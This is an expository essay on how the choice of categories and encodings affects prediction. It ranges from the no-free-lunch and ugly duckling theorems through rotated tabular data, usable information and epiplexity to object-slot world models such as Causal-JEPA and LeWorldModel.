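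Under the theorem's assumption that all combinations of answers are equally likely, the first five answers carry no information about the others, so nobody could learn anything. Almost all the tasks it averages over have no pattern. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million possible cases, and fewer than one in 10²⁹ of the ways to answer them all can be described in even 100 fewer bits than the full list of answers. People can predict eclipses, so the actual world is not typical of these tasks.

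The theorem shows that no inductive bias is best in every conceivable world. The same is true of categories, because a learner's average accuracy across all those worlds is the same whichever categories it uses. But if some patterns are more common than others, categories that allow short descriptions of the common patterns can help a learner that prefers short descriptions. The theorem doesn't establish which patterns are common.

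It also holds for counts of errors, but not for log loss. If every combination of answers is equally likely, a forecaster that always says 50% loses exactly 1 bit per answer, while one that gives 90% to either answer loses 1.74 bits on average. The best forecaster in this world therefore always says 50% and never learns. After a million green emeralds, it would still give the next one a 50% chance of being blue.

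A learner needs only a fairly weak preference among hypotheses to predict much better than a forecaster who always gives green a probability of 50%. Suppose it considers only 1,000 hypotheses about the next 1,000 emeralds. In one, all are green. In the other 999, which are versions of grue, the emeralds are green up to some point and blue from then on. The learner treats all 1,000 hypotheses as equally likely. After 500 green emeralds, 501 hypotheses remain, and the next emerald is blue in only one of them, so the learner gives green a probability of 99.8%. If all 1,000 emeralds turn out to be green, its total loss is about 10 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for the 50% forecaster.

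Satosi Watanabe proved a comparable result about similarity, the ugly duckling theorem, in the 1960s. If every way of picking out some birds from a group of two swans and a duckling counts as a property, the two swans share two properties: being one of the two swans and being one of the three birds. The first swan and the duckling also share two: being one of that pair and being one of the three birds. In general, any two of *n* distinguishable things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² such properties.

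Counting shared properties therefore can't show that the swans are more alike than a swan and the duckling. Some properties have to count for more than others, as they do in the innate sense of similarity that Quine describes. The theorem doesn't show whether one weighting predicts better than another. Watanabe gives "is either the first swan or the duckling" the same weight as "has a long neck", but people who want to predict what a bird eats have good reason to give more weight to the long neck.

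### How much can the wrong language cost?

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff developed a theory of prediction that gives the expression view a good reply to all this. Solomonoff's learner considers every program in a universal programming language, which can carry out any computation. A program *L* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count more. The learner then combines the weighted predictions of all the programs that fit the data so far.

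Suppose two such learners, A and B, use different languages, and a translator *c* bits long lets A's language run B's programs. Every program of length *L* in B's language then has a counterpart of length *L* + *c* in A's. For any sequence of data *x*, it follows that

$$P_A(x) \ge 2^{-c}\,P_B(x)$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$\text{total loss of A} \le \text{total loss of B} + c$$

The bound on A's total extra loss doesn't grow with the amount of data. If the translator is 2,000 bits long, A's extra loss over a million predictions is at most 0.002 bits per prediction. Over a hundred predictions, the bound is 20 bits per prediction, which is too loose to be useful for yes-or-no questions, because always predicting 50% gives a loss of only 1 bit per question.

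The same arithmetic applies to the emeralds. The English speaker's initial probability for "all green" was 99 times the grue speaker's, so on green emeralds the grue speaker can never fall behind by more than log₂ 99, or 6.63 bits. But the bound doesn't determine when the loss occurs. The grue speaker matched the English speaker on the first 1,000 emeralds, then fell behind by the full 6.63 bits on a single one. Two learners can therefore be equally accurate for a long time and still disagree about the next case.

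There is also no limit on *c*. Someone could design a universal language in which the true laws of physics take a billion more bits to state than some grue-like alternative, and a learner using that language might predict badly for an impractically long time. The bound also assumes that the learner considers every computable hypothesis. No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, and practical learners leave most hypotheses out. If a learner gives the truth no weight, for instance by assuming that *x* and *y* in the earlier example change independently, its extra loss can grow without limit.

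David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem about the merging of opinions in 1962. If two Bayesian forecasters agree about which events have zero probability, each is certain that their forecasts for the entire future will converge as they see more data. The theorem gives no general rate for this convergence. The English speaker and the grue speaker meet the theorem's condition, but their opinions merge only after *t*.

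The condition is also stricter than it looks. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, and another spreads belief smoothly over every possible bias. The second person gives zero probability to the coin landing heads exactly half the time in the long run, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. (If the coin is fair, their forecasts for the next toss converge anyway.)

### Learners that don't care how inputs are mixed

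Solomonoff's bound is most reassuring for learners with a lot of data. Research on learning from tables shows what can happen with less data. Each row of a table is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a feature, such as age. A rotation replaces the columns with mixtures of them. For example, it might replace two columns with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, much like replacing *u* and *v* with *x* and *y*. A rotation is an invertible recoding that also preserves the distance between every pair of rows.

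Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learner rotationally invariant if rotating both the training cases and the test cases leaves its predictions unchanged. Such a learner is equally accurate with the original columns and the rotated ones. Ng proves that for any rotationally invariant learner there is an easy task, in which the answer is yes whenever one particular feature is above a threshold, where the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of features. With a good method for selecting features, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 1,000 features to a million multiplies the first requirement by 1,000 and the second by about 2.

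A small detail of the learner can determine whether its categories affect how many examples it needs. Logistic regression forecasts yes-or-no answers by turning a weighted sum of the features into a probability. To keep it from fitting chance patterns in the data, engineers penalize large weights. The L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and the L1 penalty adds up their sizes. Suppose the right weights are 1 for one feature and 0 for 99 others, and a rotation spreads that feature evenly over all 100 columns. The right weights now all have size 0.1. Their L2 penalty is still 1, but their L1 penalty has risen from 1 to 10, which pushes the learner away from them much more strongly.

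Ng compared the two penalties using 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, only one of which mattered. As Ng added irrelevant features, the error rate quickly approached 50% with the L2 penalty but stayed low with the L1 penalty, even at 1,000 features. The L1 penalty was also clearly better on log loss.

Many popular learners are rotationally invariant, including ordinary neural networks if their random starting weights favour no direction. Decision trees that test one feature at a time are not. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) analyses a simple task with *d* random features, one of which determines the answer. A simple learner that isn't rotationally invariant can learn this task from one example, but a rotationally invariant learner still has an expected loss of at least (1 − *k*/*d*)² after *k* examples. With 1,000 features and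 500 examples, that bound is a quarter of the loss from always predicting zero.

That bound falls to zero once there are as many examples as features. But *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) proves that if the answers contain random noise, invariant learners remain at a disadvantage even with more examples than features. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) extends the analysis to logistic loss, which is log loss for yes-or-no answers.

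This doesn't make the original columns better for every learner. If the L1 learner were given the inverse rotation, it would do as well as before, just as Huang's recoded model does by converting its states back. Without the inverse rotation, it has to learn the right mixture of columns from its examples, and it has too few of them.

### Rotating real tables

The tasks in these theorems are artificial. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) tested rotations on real data. They assembled 45 datasets, limited most training sets to 10,000 cases, and found that methods combining many decision trees beat the neural networks of the time. For the rotation experiment, they used the 15 classification datasets with only numerical features.

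Rotating the columns reversed the ranking. The tree-based methods lost accuracy and fell below the neural networks. The FT Transformer, a network that encodes each feature separately before combining them, also lost accuracy. The Resnet, a simpler network, kept its accuracy and so overtook the FT Transformer.

A decision tree sorts examples using tests such as whether a patient is over 60. After a rotation, each column mixes age with weight, income and the other features, so the tree needs many tests to approximate the same dividing line, and examples to choose each test. When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the less important half of the features before rotating, the rotation reduced accuracy less, as Ng's theorem would suggest. They conclude that tables have a natural set of columns, because features such as age and weight carry meaning individually.

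The experiment is good evidence for the accuracy view, since the rotation removed no information and the learners stayed the same. But the people who made the tables probably chose many of the columns because they expected them to matter. So some of the trees' advantage may come from human knowledge built into the columns that only some learners can use.

*Back to the Roots* (Finke, Hein and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect in simulated data from the Large Hadron Collider. The task was to find rare signs of a new particle using four physical features. The researchers scored each classifier by how much it would improve the statistical significance of a discovery. Their boosted trees, which are trained in sequence to correct earlier errors, scored about 15 at best, and rotating the features cut that in half. A neural network's score fell by about 2 points. When the researchers added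 three columns of random noise before rotating, the trees did no better than chance, but the network still beat it.

### Tabular models since 2022

Engineers can also teach a network what tables are usually like. Hollmann and colleagues trained their network, TabPFN, on about nine million artificial datasets, which they generated from random causal models and random neural networks, favouring simple ones. Given a new table with some answers filled in, TabPFN predicts the others immediately, with no further training. Its predictions approximate those a Bayesian learner would make if the artificial datasets represented that learner's initial beliefs. The designers therefore control TabPFN's inductive bias by deciding which datasets to generate.

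Hollmann and colleagues repeated the rotation test on three models. Rotation reduced accuracy most for LightGBM, a system of boosted trees, only slightly for TabPFN, and not at all for an ordinary neural network. TabPFN had acquired a mild bias toward the original columns. It also became less accurate when the researchers added uninformative features, which were too rare in its artificial training data.

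Another paper called *TabPFN* (2025), written for statisticians, reports that a later version sometimes beats LASSO (linear regression with an L1 penalty), even on data that satisfy LASSO's assumptions. A broad learned bias can therefore compete with one designed for the task.

Trees have since lost the clear lead they had in 2022. *TabArena* (2025), an actively maintained benchmark, found that boosted trees were still strong, but that deep learning matched them when given more computing time and pretrained models like TabPFN excelled on smaller datasets. *TabPFN-3* (May 2026) reported that its strongest version led every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points on TabArena, which corresponds to winning about three out of four comparisons. *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reported even higher ratings.

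The lead doesn't hold on every dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 outperformed CatBoost, another boosted-tree system, on 13 of 14 datasets about whether borrowers default and 6 of 7 about how much lenders lose when they do. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the boosted-tree system XGBoost scored higher than TabPFN-3 on two large collections of intensive-care records and lower on data about diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer.

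Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, asked whether tabular foundation models still benefit when people re-encode the columns by hand. They tried 26 changes to the input on 13 small datasets, using successive versions of TabPFN and a similar model called TabICL. On the median classification dataset, the best change raised the first TabPFN's score by 1.21 points on a 100-point scale, but TabPFN-3's by only 0.25. These figures overstate the benefit of re-encoding, because the researchers picked the best change after seeing the results. The typical change didn't help any version.

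Their results also show that coarsening columns can hurt predictions much more than recoding them. On a dataset about aircraft noise, TabPFN-3 had an average error of 1.01 with the original columns. Rescaling the columns, or taking their logarithms or square roots, left the error between 1.01 and 1.02. Sorting the values in each column into bins of equal width raised it to 3.53. However, most of the harmless changes recoded one column at a time, and models of this kind already rescale each column themselves. Rotation is harder to undo because it mixes columns.

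In *RoFE*, Qiao, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a case where mixing the columns helps. They used TabICL to classify pictures. An image encoder first turns each picture into 768 or more numbers, none of which has a meaning like "age". That is too many columns for TabICL, so engineers usually compress them with principal component analysis, which describes the pictures by fewer directions, starting with those along which they vary most. TabICL then rescales every column to the same spread.

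With few labelled pictures, this procedure can destroy the information about which pictures are alike. Qiao and colleagues prove that with *n* labelled pictures and *n* − 1 columns, every pair ends up exactly √(2*n*) apart, whatever the pictures show. Giving every direction equal weight makes all the pictures equally similar, much as in Watanabe's example of the swans and the duckling.

To solve this, the researchers rotate the columns before TabICL rescales them. Each new column mixes all the directions, so the columns already have nearly equal spreads and the rescaling does little harm. They rotate only the numbers that come from pictures, not ordinary columns such as age.

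On 24 sets of pictures, they measured how often the model ranked a randomly chosen member of a class above a non-member. With 25 labelled pictures per class, rotation raised the average from 72.0% to 74.8%. They also averaged the predictions from four rotations, which may account for some of the gain. With 500 labelled pictures per class, the gain was 0.5 points, and with all the labels, both methods scored 84.3%.

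## Why do categories matter when computation is limited?

A rotated table is a problem for a learner with few examples, but a recoding can also matter to a predictor with unlimited examples if its computation is limited. Suppose we toss two fair coins, let *a* and *b* be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and try to predict whether the coins differ. The values of *a* and *b* determine the answer, but a logistic predictor, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, cannot compute it. Its sums for (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the coins differ, always have the same total as its sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1), where they match. Weights that favour "differ" when the coins differ therefore favour it just as much, on average, when they match. The best the predictor can do is forecast 50% every time, for a loss of 1 bit per forecast, which is the same loss it would have with no information about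 the coins.

We can now replace *b* with a third bit, *c*, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. This recoding is invertible, because *b* equals *a* when *c* is 0 and is the opposite of *a* when *c* is 1. With a weight of 20 on *c* and a constant of −10, the logistic predictor's loss falls to 0.00007 bits, and scaling both up brings it arbitrarily close to zero.

The pair (*a*, *c*) is worse for some tasks, such as predicting *b*. A logistic predictor does this perfectly from (*a*, *b*) but learns nothing from (*a*, *c*), because *b* is 1 exactly when *a* and *c* differ. A slightly more capable predictor that can also use the product *ab* as an input doesn't need to be given *c*. It can calculate *c* as *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match.

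Encryption is the extreme case. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, and someone with unlimited time could recover the original by trying every key. But someone with limited time and no key can guess the message's topic only about as well as someone who never saw the message.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn these examples into a definition. Let *V* be the family of predictors that someone is able to use, such as all logistic predictors. The lowest average log loss that any member of *V* can reach when it predicts *Y* from *X* is

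$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

where *f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that the predictor *f* gives to the outcome *y* after receiving *x*. Write *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) for the lowest loss without any input. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Xu and colleagues require every family of predictors to include some that ignore their input, so this difference can't be negative. For logistic predictors, the usable information about whether the coins differ is 0 bits from (*a*, *b*) and 1 bit from (*a*, *c*). Ordinary mutual information, which places no limit on the predictor, is 1 bit in both cases.

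Computation can never increase ordinary information, because a function of *X* can't contain any information about *Y* that *X* doesn't. But it can increase usable information by doing in advance some of the work that the predictor can't do. Calculating *c* does this for the coins, and decryption does it for the message. Xu and colleagues use the same idea to explain why neural networks compute features from pixels. The features contain no more information about a picture's label than the pixels do, but a simple classifier can use more of the information in the features.

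Further processing can also make information less usable. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much information linear predictors could extract from the layers of ELMo, a language model with an input layer and two layers that take account of the surrounding words. The first of these two layers gave 0.99 more bits than the input layer about a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence. The second, which ELMo computes from the first, gave only 0.81 more bits than the input layer.

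When the family of predictors contains every function, invertible recodings again allow equally accurate prediction, because some predictor in the family undoes the recoding first, as in Huang's proof. Hewitt and colleagues point out the odd consequence that if someone gave every sentence its own arbitrary number, the numbers would have the same mutual information with any property of the sentences as BERT's representations do.

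A limited family of predictors may not include one that can undo the recoding. Logistic predictors can undo any invertible linear recoding by changing their weights, so the sum and difference of *u* and *v* are as usable to them as *u* and *v*. They can't undo the step from *b* to *c*, which isn't linear. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) applies the same point to comparisons between networks. Two representations that are different for a rigid predictor may be identical for a more flexible one.

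Usable information is measured with the best predictor in the family, but finding that predictor can be much harder than using it. Suppose a learner sees *n* coin flips at a time and must predict whether a fixed, unknown subset of the coins shows an odd number of heads. With enough memory, it can treat each example as an equation and identify the subset from about *n* examples. Ran Raz proved that if the learner's memory grows more slowly than *n*², it needs exponentially many examples. Now suppose we recode the coins as *n* bits without losing information, and one of those bits records whether the subset shows an odd number of heads. The learner then only has to find the bit that always matches the target, which takes little more than log₂ *n* examples, or a few more than 10 for 1,000 coins.

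### Structure and apparent randomness

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the time for training and forecasting together. They also divide what a limited forecaster faces into a part it can learn and a part that looks random to it. Consider every program *P* that gives probabilities for some data *X* within a time limit *T*, and choose the one with the lowest total of program length and expected loss:

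$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(X)\right] \right\}$$

The epiplexity of the data is the length of *P*\* in bits, and their time-bounded entropy is the expected loss of *P*\*. Fair coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because "every toss is 50%" is a very short program. The string 010101… has little of either. A long program is the best choice only if it lowers the loss by more than its own length, so high epiplexity means the data contain many regularities worth learning.

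A pseudorandom generator shows why the time limit matters. It is a short program that stretches a random seed of, say, 256 bits into a million digits that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed, and for them the digits contain at most 256 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a forecaster limited to fast programs, such digits have nearly the entropy of real coin tosses and almost no epiplexity. (The proof assumes that such generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.)

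Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the training curve. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far the loss at each step exceeds the final loss. The total is zero for noise, because the loss never falls, and small for trivial data, because the loss falls at once. The total is large when the loss falls substantially over a long period.

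One test used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, they quickly learned to predict perfectly. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as the networks received more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was by far the highest. All three rules are equally short, and a forecaster with enough time could predict without error under any of them by applying the rule 48 times.

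### The same data in a different order

Changing the order in which a model predicts the parts of its data is an invertible recoding. A forecaster with unlimited computation has the same total loss whether it predicts *X* and then *Y* given *X*, or *Y* and then *X* given *Y*, but a forecaster with limited computation may not. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard, so a limited model that has to predict all three numbers will do better if the primes come first.

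Finzi and colleagues prove a general version for one-way permutations, which are functions that rearrange the possible inputs and are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, a fast forecaster loses more bits when it predicts the output before the input than when it predicts the input first. As the inputs get longer, the extra loss eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the logarithm of their length. The researchers also trained transformers on eight steps of rule 30, which experts believe is hard to reverse. The models predicted the result from the starting row as well as anyone could, but at every size the researchers tried, they predicted the starting row from the result less well than a forecaster with unlimited computation would.

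One experiment trained models on games from the chess site Lichess. Some models read the moves of each game and then the final position, which they could predict just by keeping track of the pieces. Others read the final position first and then had to predict the moves that led to it. The position-first models had higher loss but also higher estimated epiplexity. With very little computation, the difference disappeared, perhaps because the models then learned only surface statistics that both orders share.

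Finzi and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on two new tasks. The two were equally accurate on chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move. The position-first models, despite their worse training loss, were clearly more accurate at judging how far ahead one player is, measured in hundredths of a pawn. This second task differs more from predicting moves, so it is the larger distribution shift.

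The researchers think that working backwards from a position made the models represent the board in more depth. But both new tasks begin with a position, and only the position-first models had practised predicting anything from one. This practice may explain some of their advantage, although it should have helped with the puzzles too. The experiment is good evidence that a lossless change in the data's form can alter what a model learns, but weaker evidence that epiplexity is the reason.

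Finzi and colleagues themselves warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, because it measures how much structure a model learns, whatever that structure is about. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves a similar limitation of a formula that other researchers use to approximate epiplexity. It constructs two representations that get the same score, even though a linear classifier sorts every case correctly with one and does no better than chance with the other.

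Pictures contain a lot of information but relatively little epiplexity. In one collection of small computer-generated pictures, more than 99% of the information was random to Finzi and colleagues' models, mostly because exact pixel values are unpredictable. In their estimates for larger datasets, based on published training results, replacing pixels with learned picture codes raised epiplexity considerably. They suggest that the codes let a model focus on larger structures. However, such codes usually discard fine detail, so this change coarsens the data, and the chess reordering is the cleaner test.

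### Gliders and other patterns

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970, is a cellular automaton on a grid. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Everything that happens on the board follows from this rule, which is defined only in terms of individual cells. But some groups of cells behave like objects. The best known is the glider, a group of five live cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

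Suppose a glider is crossing an otherwise empty board of 2,000 by 2,000 cells, and someone wants to know where it will be after 4,000 steps. A program that updates every cell will perform 16 billion updates. Someone who knows about gliders divides 4,000 by 4 and moves the glider 1,000 cells along its diagonal. Both get the right answer, so a forecaster who can afford the updates has no need of the word "glider". A forecaster who can't afford them will predict much better with it. (A video model that gives each object its own slot aims at a similar saving.)

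The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this example in "Real Patterns" (1991) to argue about what exists. He proposed that a pattern is really present in data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every bit, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. Gliders meet this condition, and so do larger structures. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so Dennett imagined a huge board containing a machine that plays chess. Someone who recognizes the machine can predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Dennett was mainly interested in beliefs and desires, which he thought were patterns of this kind in people's behaviour.

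A forecaster who uses these patterns gives up certainty. A glider may hit debris that the forecaster overlooked, and the chess machine may play a bad move. Dennett thought people often accept such errors because the forecasts take so little computation. He also described two observers who find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and who both make money betting on them. He thought there may be no further fact about which pattern is right. But one observer may well have a lower average log loss, and a third person with time to consult both patterns could do at least as well as either.

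The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for coarse descriptions that give up detail but keep certainty. In work published in 2004 and 2006, they divided the row of an elementary cellular automaton into blocks of equal size and used a fixed table to replace each block with a single cell. They then searched for a rule that could predict the coarse row several steps later, without error, from the current coarse row alone. This requirement amounts to Kemeny and Snell's condition for merging states, applied to a deterministic process.

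Rule 146 gives a simple example. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Under this rule, a run of three 1s can only have come from a run of five one step earlier, which can only have come from a run of seven, and that from a run of nine. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three and call a block solid if all its cells are 1. A block will be solid three steps from now only if it and the blocks on both sides of it are solid now, because those three blocks make up the required run of nine. Someone who records only which blocks are solid can therefore predict without error which will be solid later.

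This forecast is always right, but it is nearly useless because solid blocks quickly become rare. If the row starts at random, one block in eight is solid at first, one in 512 after three steps, and one in 32,768 after six. Someone who knew nothing about the starting row and always gave a block a 1/512 chance of being solid after three steps would lose only 0.02 bits per forecast. The coarse description also leaves out nearly all of the detailed pattern.

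Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse versions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, using blocks of two to four cells. They found none for the other 16, including rule 30. One of the 240 was rule 110, which can carry out any computation. There is therefore no general shortcut for predicting its detailed behaviour over long periods, but some coarse facts about it are predictable.

Finzi and colleagues tested when a forecaster should stop tracking large patterns and simulate the cells instead. They trained two kinds of transformer on rule 54, which also produces gliders. One kind predicted the final row directly. The other first wrote out the rows in between, so it could apply the rule one step at a time. With limited computation, the direct models had the lower total of program length and loss, and their estimated epiplexity at first rose as computation increased. Past a certain amount,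 the step-by-step models suddenly had the lower total, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply.

The researchers think the direct models had been learning about more and more kinds of glider and collision, while the step-by-step models had found the short rule. They infer this from the losses and estimated program lengths, which are indirect evidence about what the networks represent. If they are right, the best categories for predicting the same automaton depend on how much computation is available. Finzi and colleagues expect sudden drops like this to be rare with natural data, because simulating the world from basic physics would take far more computation than anyone has.

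### Learning the law and the coordinates together

A predictor whose law must be a short formula is also limited, like a logistic predictor. Huang tested whether such a predictor benefits from coordinates chosen to suit it, using a simulated pendulum whose state is its angle *q* and speed *p*. Huang computed features from *q* and *p*, mixed them into 32 slightly noisy numbers, and trained encoders to compress those numbers back to two, *z*₁ and *z*₂. The law for how *z*₁ and *z*₂ change could use only ten terms, including constants, sines, cosines and squares.

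In one version, the encoder first learned coordinates that suited a neural network, and Huang then fitted a formula to those fixed coordinates. In the other, training alternated between improving the formula and adjusting the coordinates to make it simpler. The table gives averages over three training runs. Complexity is a weighted count of the terms in the formula, and the errors are mean squared errors in 80-step forecasts. The wider swings started from a larger range of angles and speeds than the training swings did.

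| | Law fitted afterwards | Law and coordinates learned together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity of the law | 26.0 | 4.67 |
| Error on familiar swings | 1.229 | 0.467 |
| Error on wider swings | 9.262 | 3.435 |
| Share of forecasts for wider swings that ran out of bounds | 17.8% | 1.7% |

In one of the runs, the law that Huang fitted afterwards had 14 terms. The law from joint training had four:

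$$\dot z_1 = -0.806\,z_2, \qquad \dot z_2 = 0.822\,z_1 + 0.177 - 0.143\,z_1^2$$

where a dot marks the rate of change. The simpler coordinates were not closer to the physical ones. A linear formula could recover the angle and speed fairly well from the coordinates learned for prediction alone (*R*² = 0.81, where 1 is perfect), but poorly from the jointly learned ones (*R*² = 0.29).

The most accurate model was a neural network using the coordinates that had needed the long formula. Those coordinates were therefore bad only for a predictor restricted to short formulas, as the coins *a* and *b* are bad only for a predictor restricted to weighted sums. Extra training may explain part of the jointly trained formula's lead, since it could have up to 600 passes through the training data, while the formula fitted afterwards had at most 65. The results also varied a lot between runs.

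Huang's second experiment keeps *q* and *p* as the coordinates and adds air resistance, which changes the speed by −0.4*p*|*p*|. When the law was limited to the terms *p* and sin *q*, its error over long forecasts was 1.280. When *p*|*p*| was also available, the error fell to 0.005. The extra term adds no information, because it can be calculated from *p*, so it plays the same role here as *c* does in the logistic predictor. A neural network that received only *q* and *p* had an error of 0.0002.

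### Restructuring what a learner already knows

Program learners can search only a limited number of programs. They look for a short one that fits some examples, and the number of candidates multiplies with every added step. Suppose a learner can combine ten basic text operations, and several programs it has found contain the same three operations in a row. It can name that sequence and rewrite the old programs to use the name. The rewritten programs do exactly what the old ones did, and anyone can expand them back into basic operations.

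The change can still determine whether the learner solves its next task. If the task needs that sequence twice, the answer is one of 1 million programs with six basic operations, but one of only 11² = 121 programs with two operations from the enlarged set. A learner with time to test 10,000 programs would almost certainly miss the answer with the old vocabulary but would be sure to find it with the new one. However, the new operation enlarges the search when a task doesn't use the sequence. If such a task needs six basic operations, the number of candidates rises from 1 million to about 1.8 million.

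Sebastijan Dumančić, Tias Guns and Andrew Cropper tested this in *Knowledge Refactoring for Inductive Program Synthesis* (2021). Their system, Knorf, restructures a learner's stored programs to make them smaller and less repetitive without changing what they compute. They tried it on transforming text and building Lego structures. In the best cases, learners that started from restructured knowledge were four times as accurate as those given the original, and learned in half the time.

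The effect can become large when new operations build on earlier ones. Kevin Ellis and colleagues described a system called DreamCoder in the same year. After solving simpler problems with lists, it took less than ten minutes to find a program that sorts numbers. Written in the basic operations, that program has 32 function calls, and the researchers estimated that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

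A learner that has to stop after ten minutes can predict with only one version of the sorting program, even though, as a defender of the expression view can point out, both versions produce the same output and a learner with unlimited time could find either. The new vocabulary also changes which programs are short. When several programs fit the examples, a learner that prefers the shortest may therefore choose a different one and make different predictions, as Goodman's grue speaker does.

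## Does dividing the world into objects improve prediction?

Designers of video models hope that representing a scene as objects will make prediction take less work, as tracking gliders does in the Game of Life. A rolling ball changes thousands of pixels from one frame to the next. A network could learn to predict those pixels without representing the ball as one thing, but designers can also build a network that has to describe each scene as a few separate objects, each with its own slot.

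Dividing the world into objects is an older idea than video models. In 2008, Carlos Diuk, Andre Cohen and Michael Littman described a world to a reinforcement learner (a program that learns from rewards) as a list of objects with attributes, such as a taxi and its position. The learner needed much less experience than learners that treated every situation as a separate state. People supplied the objects. Around 2020, systems such as C-SWM and OP3 began to find objects in pictures on their own, mostly in simple synthetic scenes.

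### How a slot model works

Most of the experiments below use PushT, a simulated task in which a small disc has to push a T-shaped block into a target position and orientation. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses four slots for this task, enough for the disc, the block, the target and the background.

The model starts with an image encoder called DINOv2, which other researchers had already trained on more than 100 million pictures. The encoder divides each frame into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and describes each of the 196 patches with 384 numbers, called features.

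The slots then compete for the patches. Each slot is a vector of 128 numbers, and the network calculates a score *m*<sub>ij</sub> for how well slot *i* matches patch *j*. The share of patch *j* that goes to slot *i* is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{m_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{m_{kj}}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the slots, so the shares of each patch add up to 1, and a slot can gain a larger share only if other slots' shares shrink. Suppose there are two slots, and a patch from the block has a score of 3 with the first and 1 with the second. Their shares are then 0.88 and 0.12. The network averages the patch features for each slot, weighted by the slot's shares, then updates the slot with the result and recalculates the scores. The first slot now resembles the block more closely. If its score rises to 4 and the second slot's falls to 0, the first slot's share of the patch rises to 0.98.

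The network learns which patches belong together without being told. It is trained to reconstruct the patch features from the slots, and one short vector can describe a group of patches more accurately if they have a lot in common. Training on video also encourages the network to keep each object in the same slot from frame to frame.

Next, a dynamics module predicts the next state of every slot from the slots in the last three frames and the disc's action. Each prediction can use all the slots, because the block's next position depends on whether the disc is touching it.

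To plan, the model converts a picture of the goal into slots as well. It samples 300 random sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and keeps the 30 whose final slots are closest to the goal's. It then samples new sequences similar to those 30 and repeats the process for 30 rounds.

### One vector or a grid of patches

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same image encoder without the slots and predicts the features of all 196 patches. Each patch is a fixed region of the image, so when the block moves, its features shift from one patch to another. The design doesn't mark those features as belonging to one object.

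At the other extreme, *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes the entire scene with a single vector of 192 numbers. Maes and colleagues train its encoder and its dynamics module together from pixels. A model that only had to predict its own encodings could succeed by giving every frame the same one, as Huang pointed out. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second training goal, which pushes the encodings towards a normal distribution that varies equally in all directions. LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

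Although LeWorldModel has no slots, its vector contains the positions of the objects. In PushT, linear formulas recovered the disc's position from the vector with a correlation of 0.97, the block's position with 0.99 and the block's angle with 0.90. With small neural networks instead of linear formulas, all three correlations were at least 0.99.

Maes and colleagues also measured the model's "surprise", the distance between the encoding it predicted and the one that followed. When an object suddenly jumped to another position, surprise rose sharply in all three test environments. When an object changed colour, surprise rose less, and the increase was not statistically significant. The model had therefore learned that objects don't jump, even though its encoding has no separate part for each object.

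### Arguments for and against building in objects

The main argument for slots is that they leave less to learn. Suppose a scene contains three objects of the same kind, each in one of 100 possible states. A learner that treats the scene as a whole must learn about 100³ = 1 million situations. If the objects affect each other only in pairs, and every pair follows the same rule, a learner that represents them separately must learn about only 100² = 10,000 combinations. Adding a fourth object raises the number of scenes to 100 million, but the second learner can apply the rule it already has. Slots should therefore help most when there are few examples, or when familiar objects appear in new combinations.

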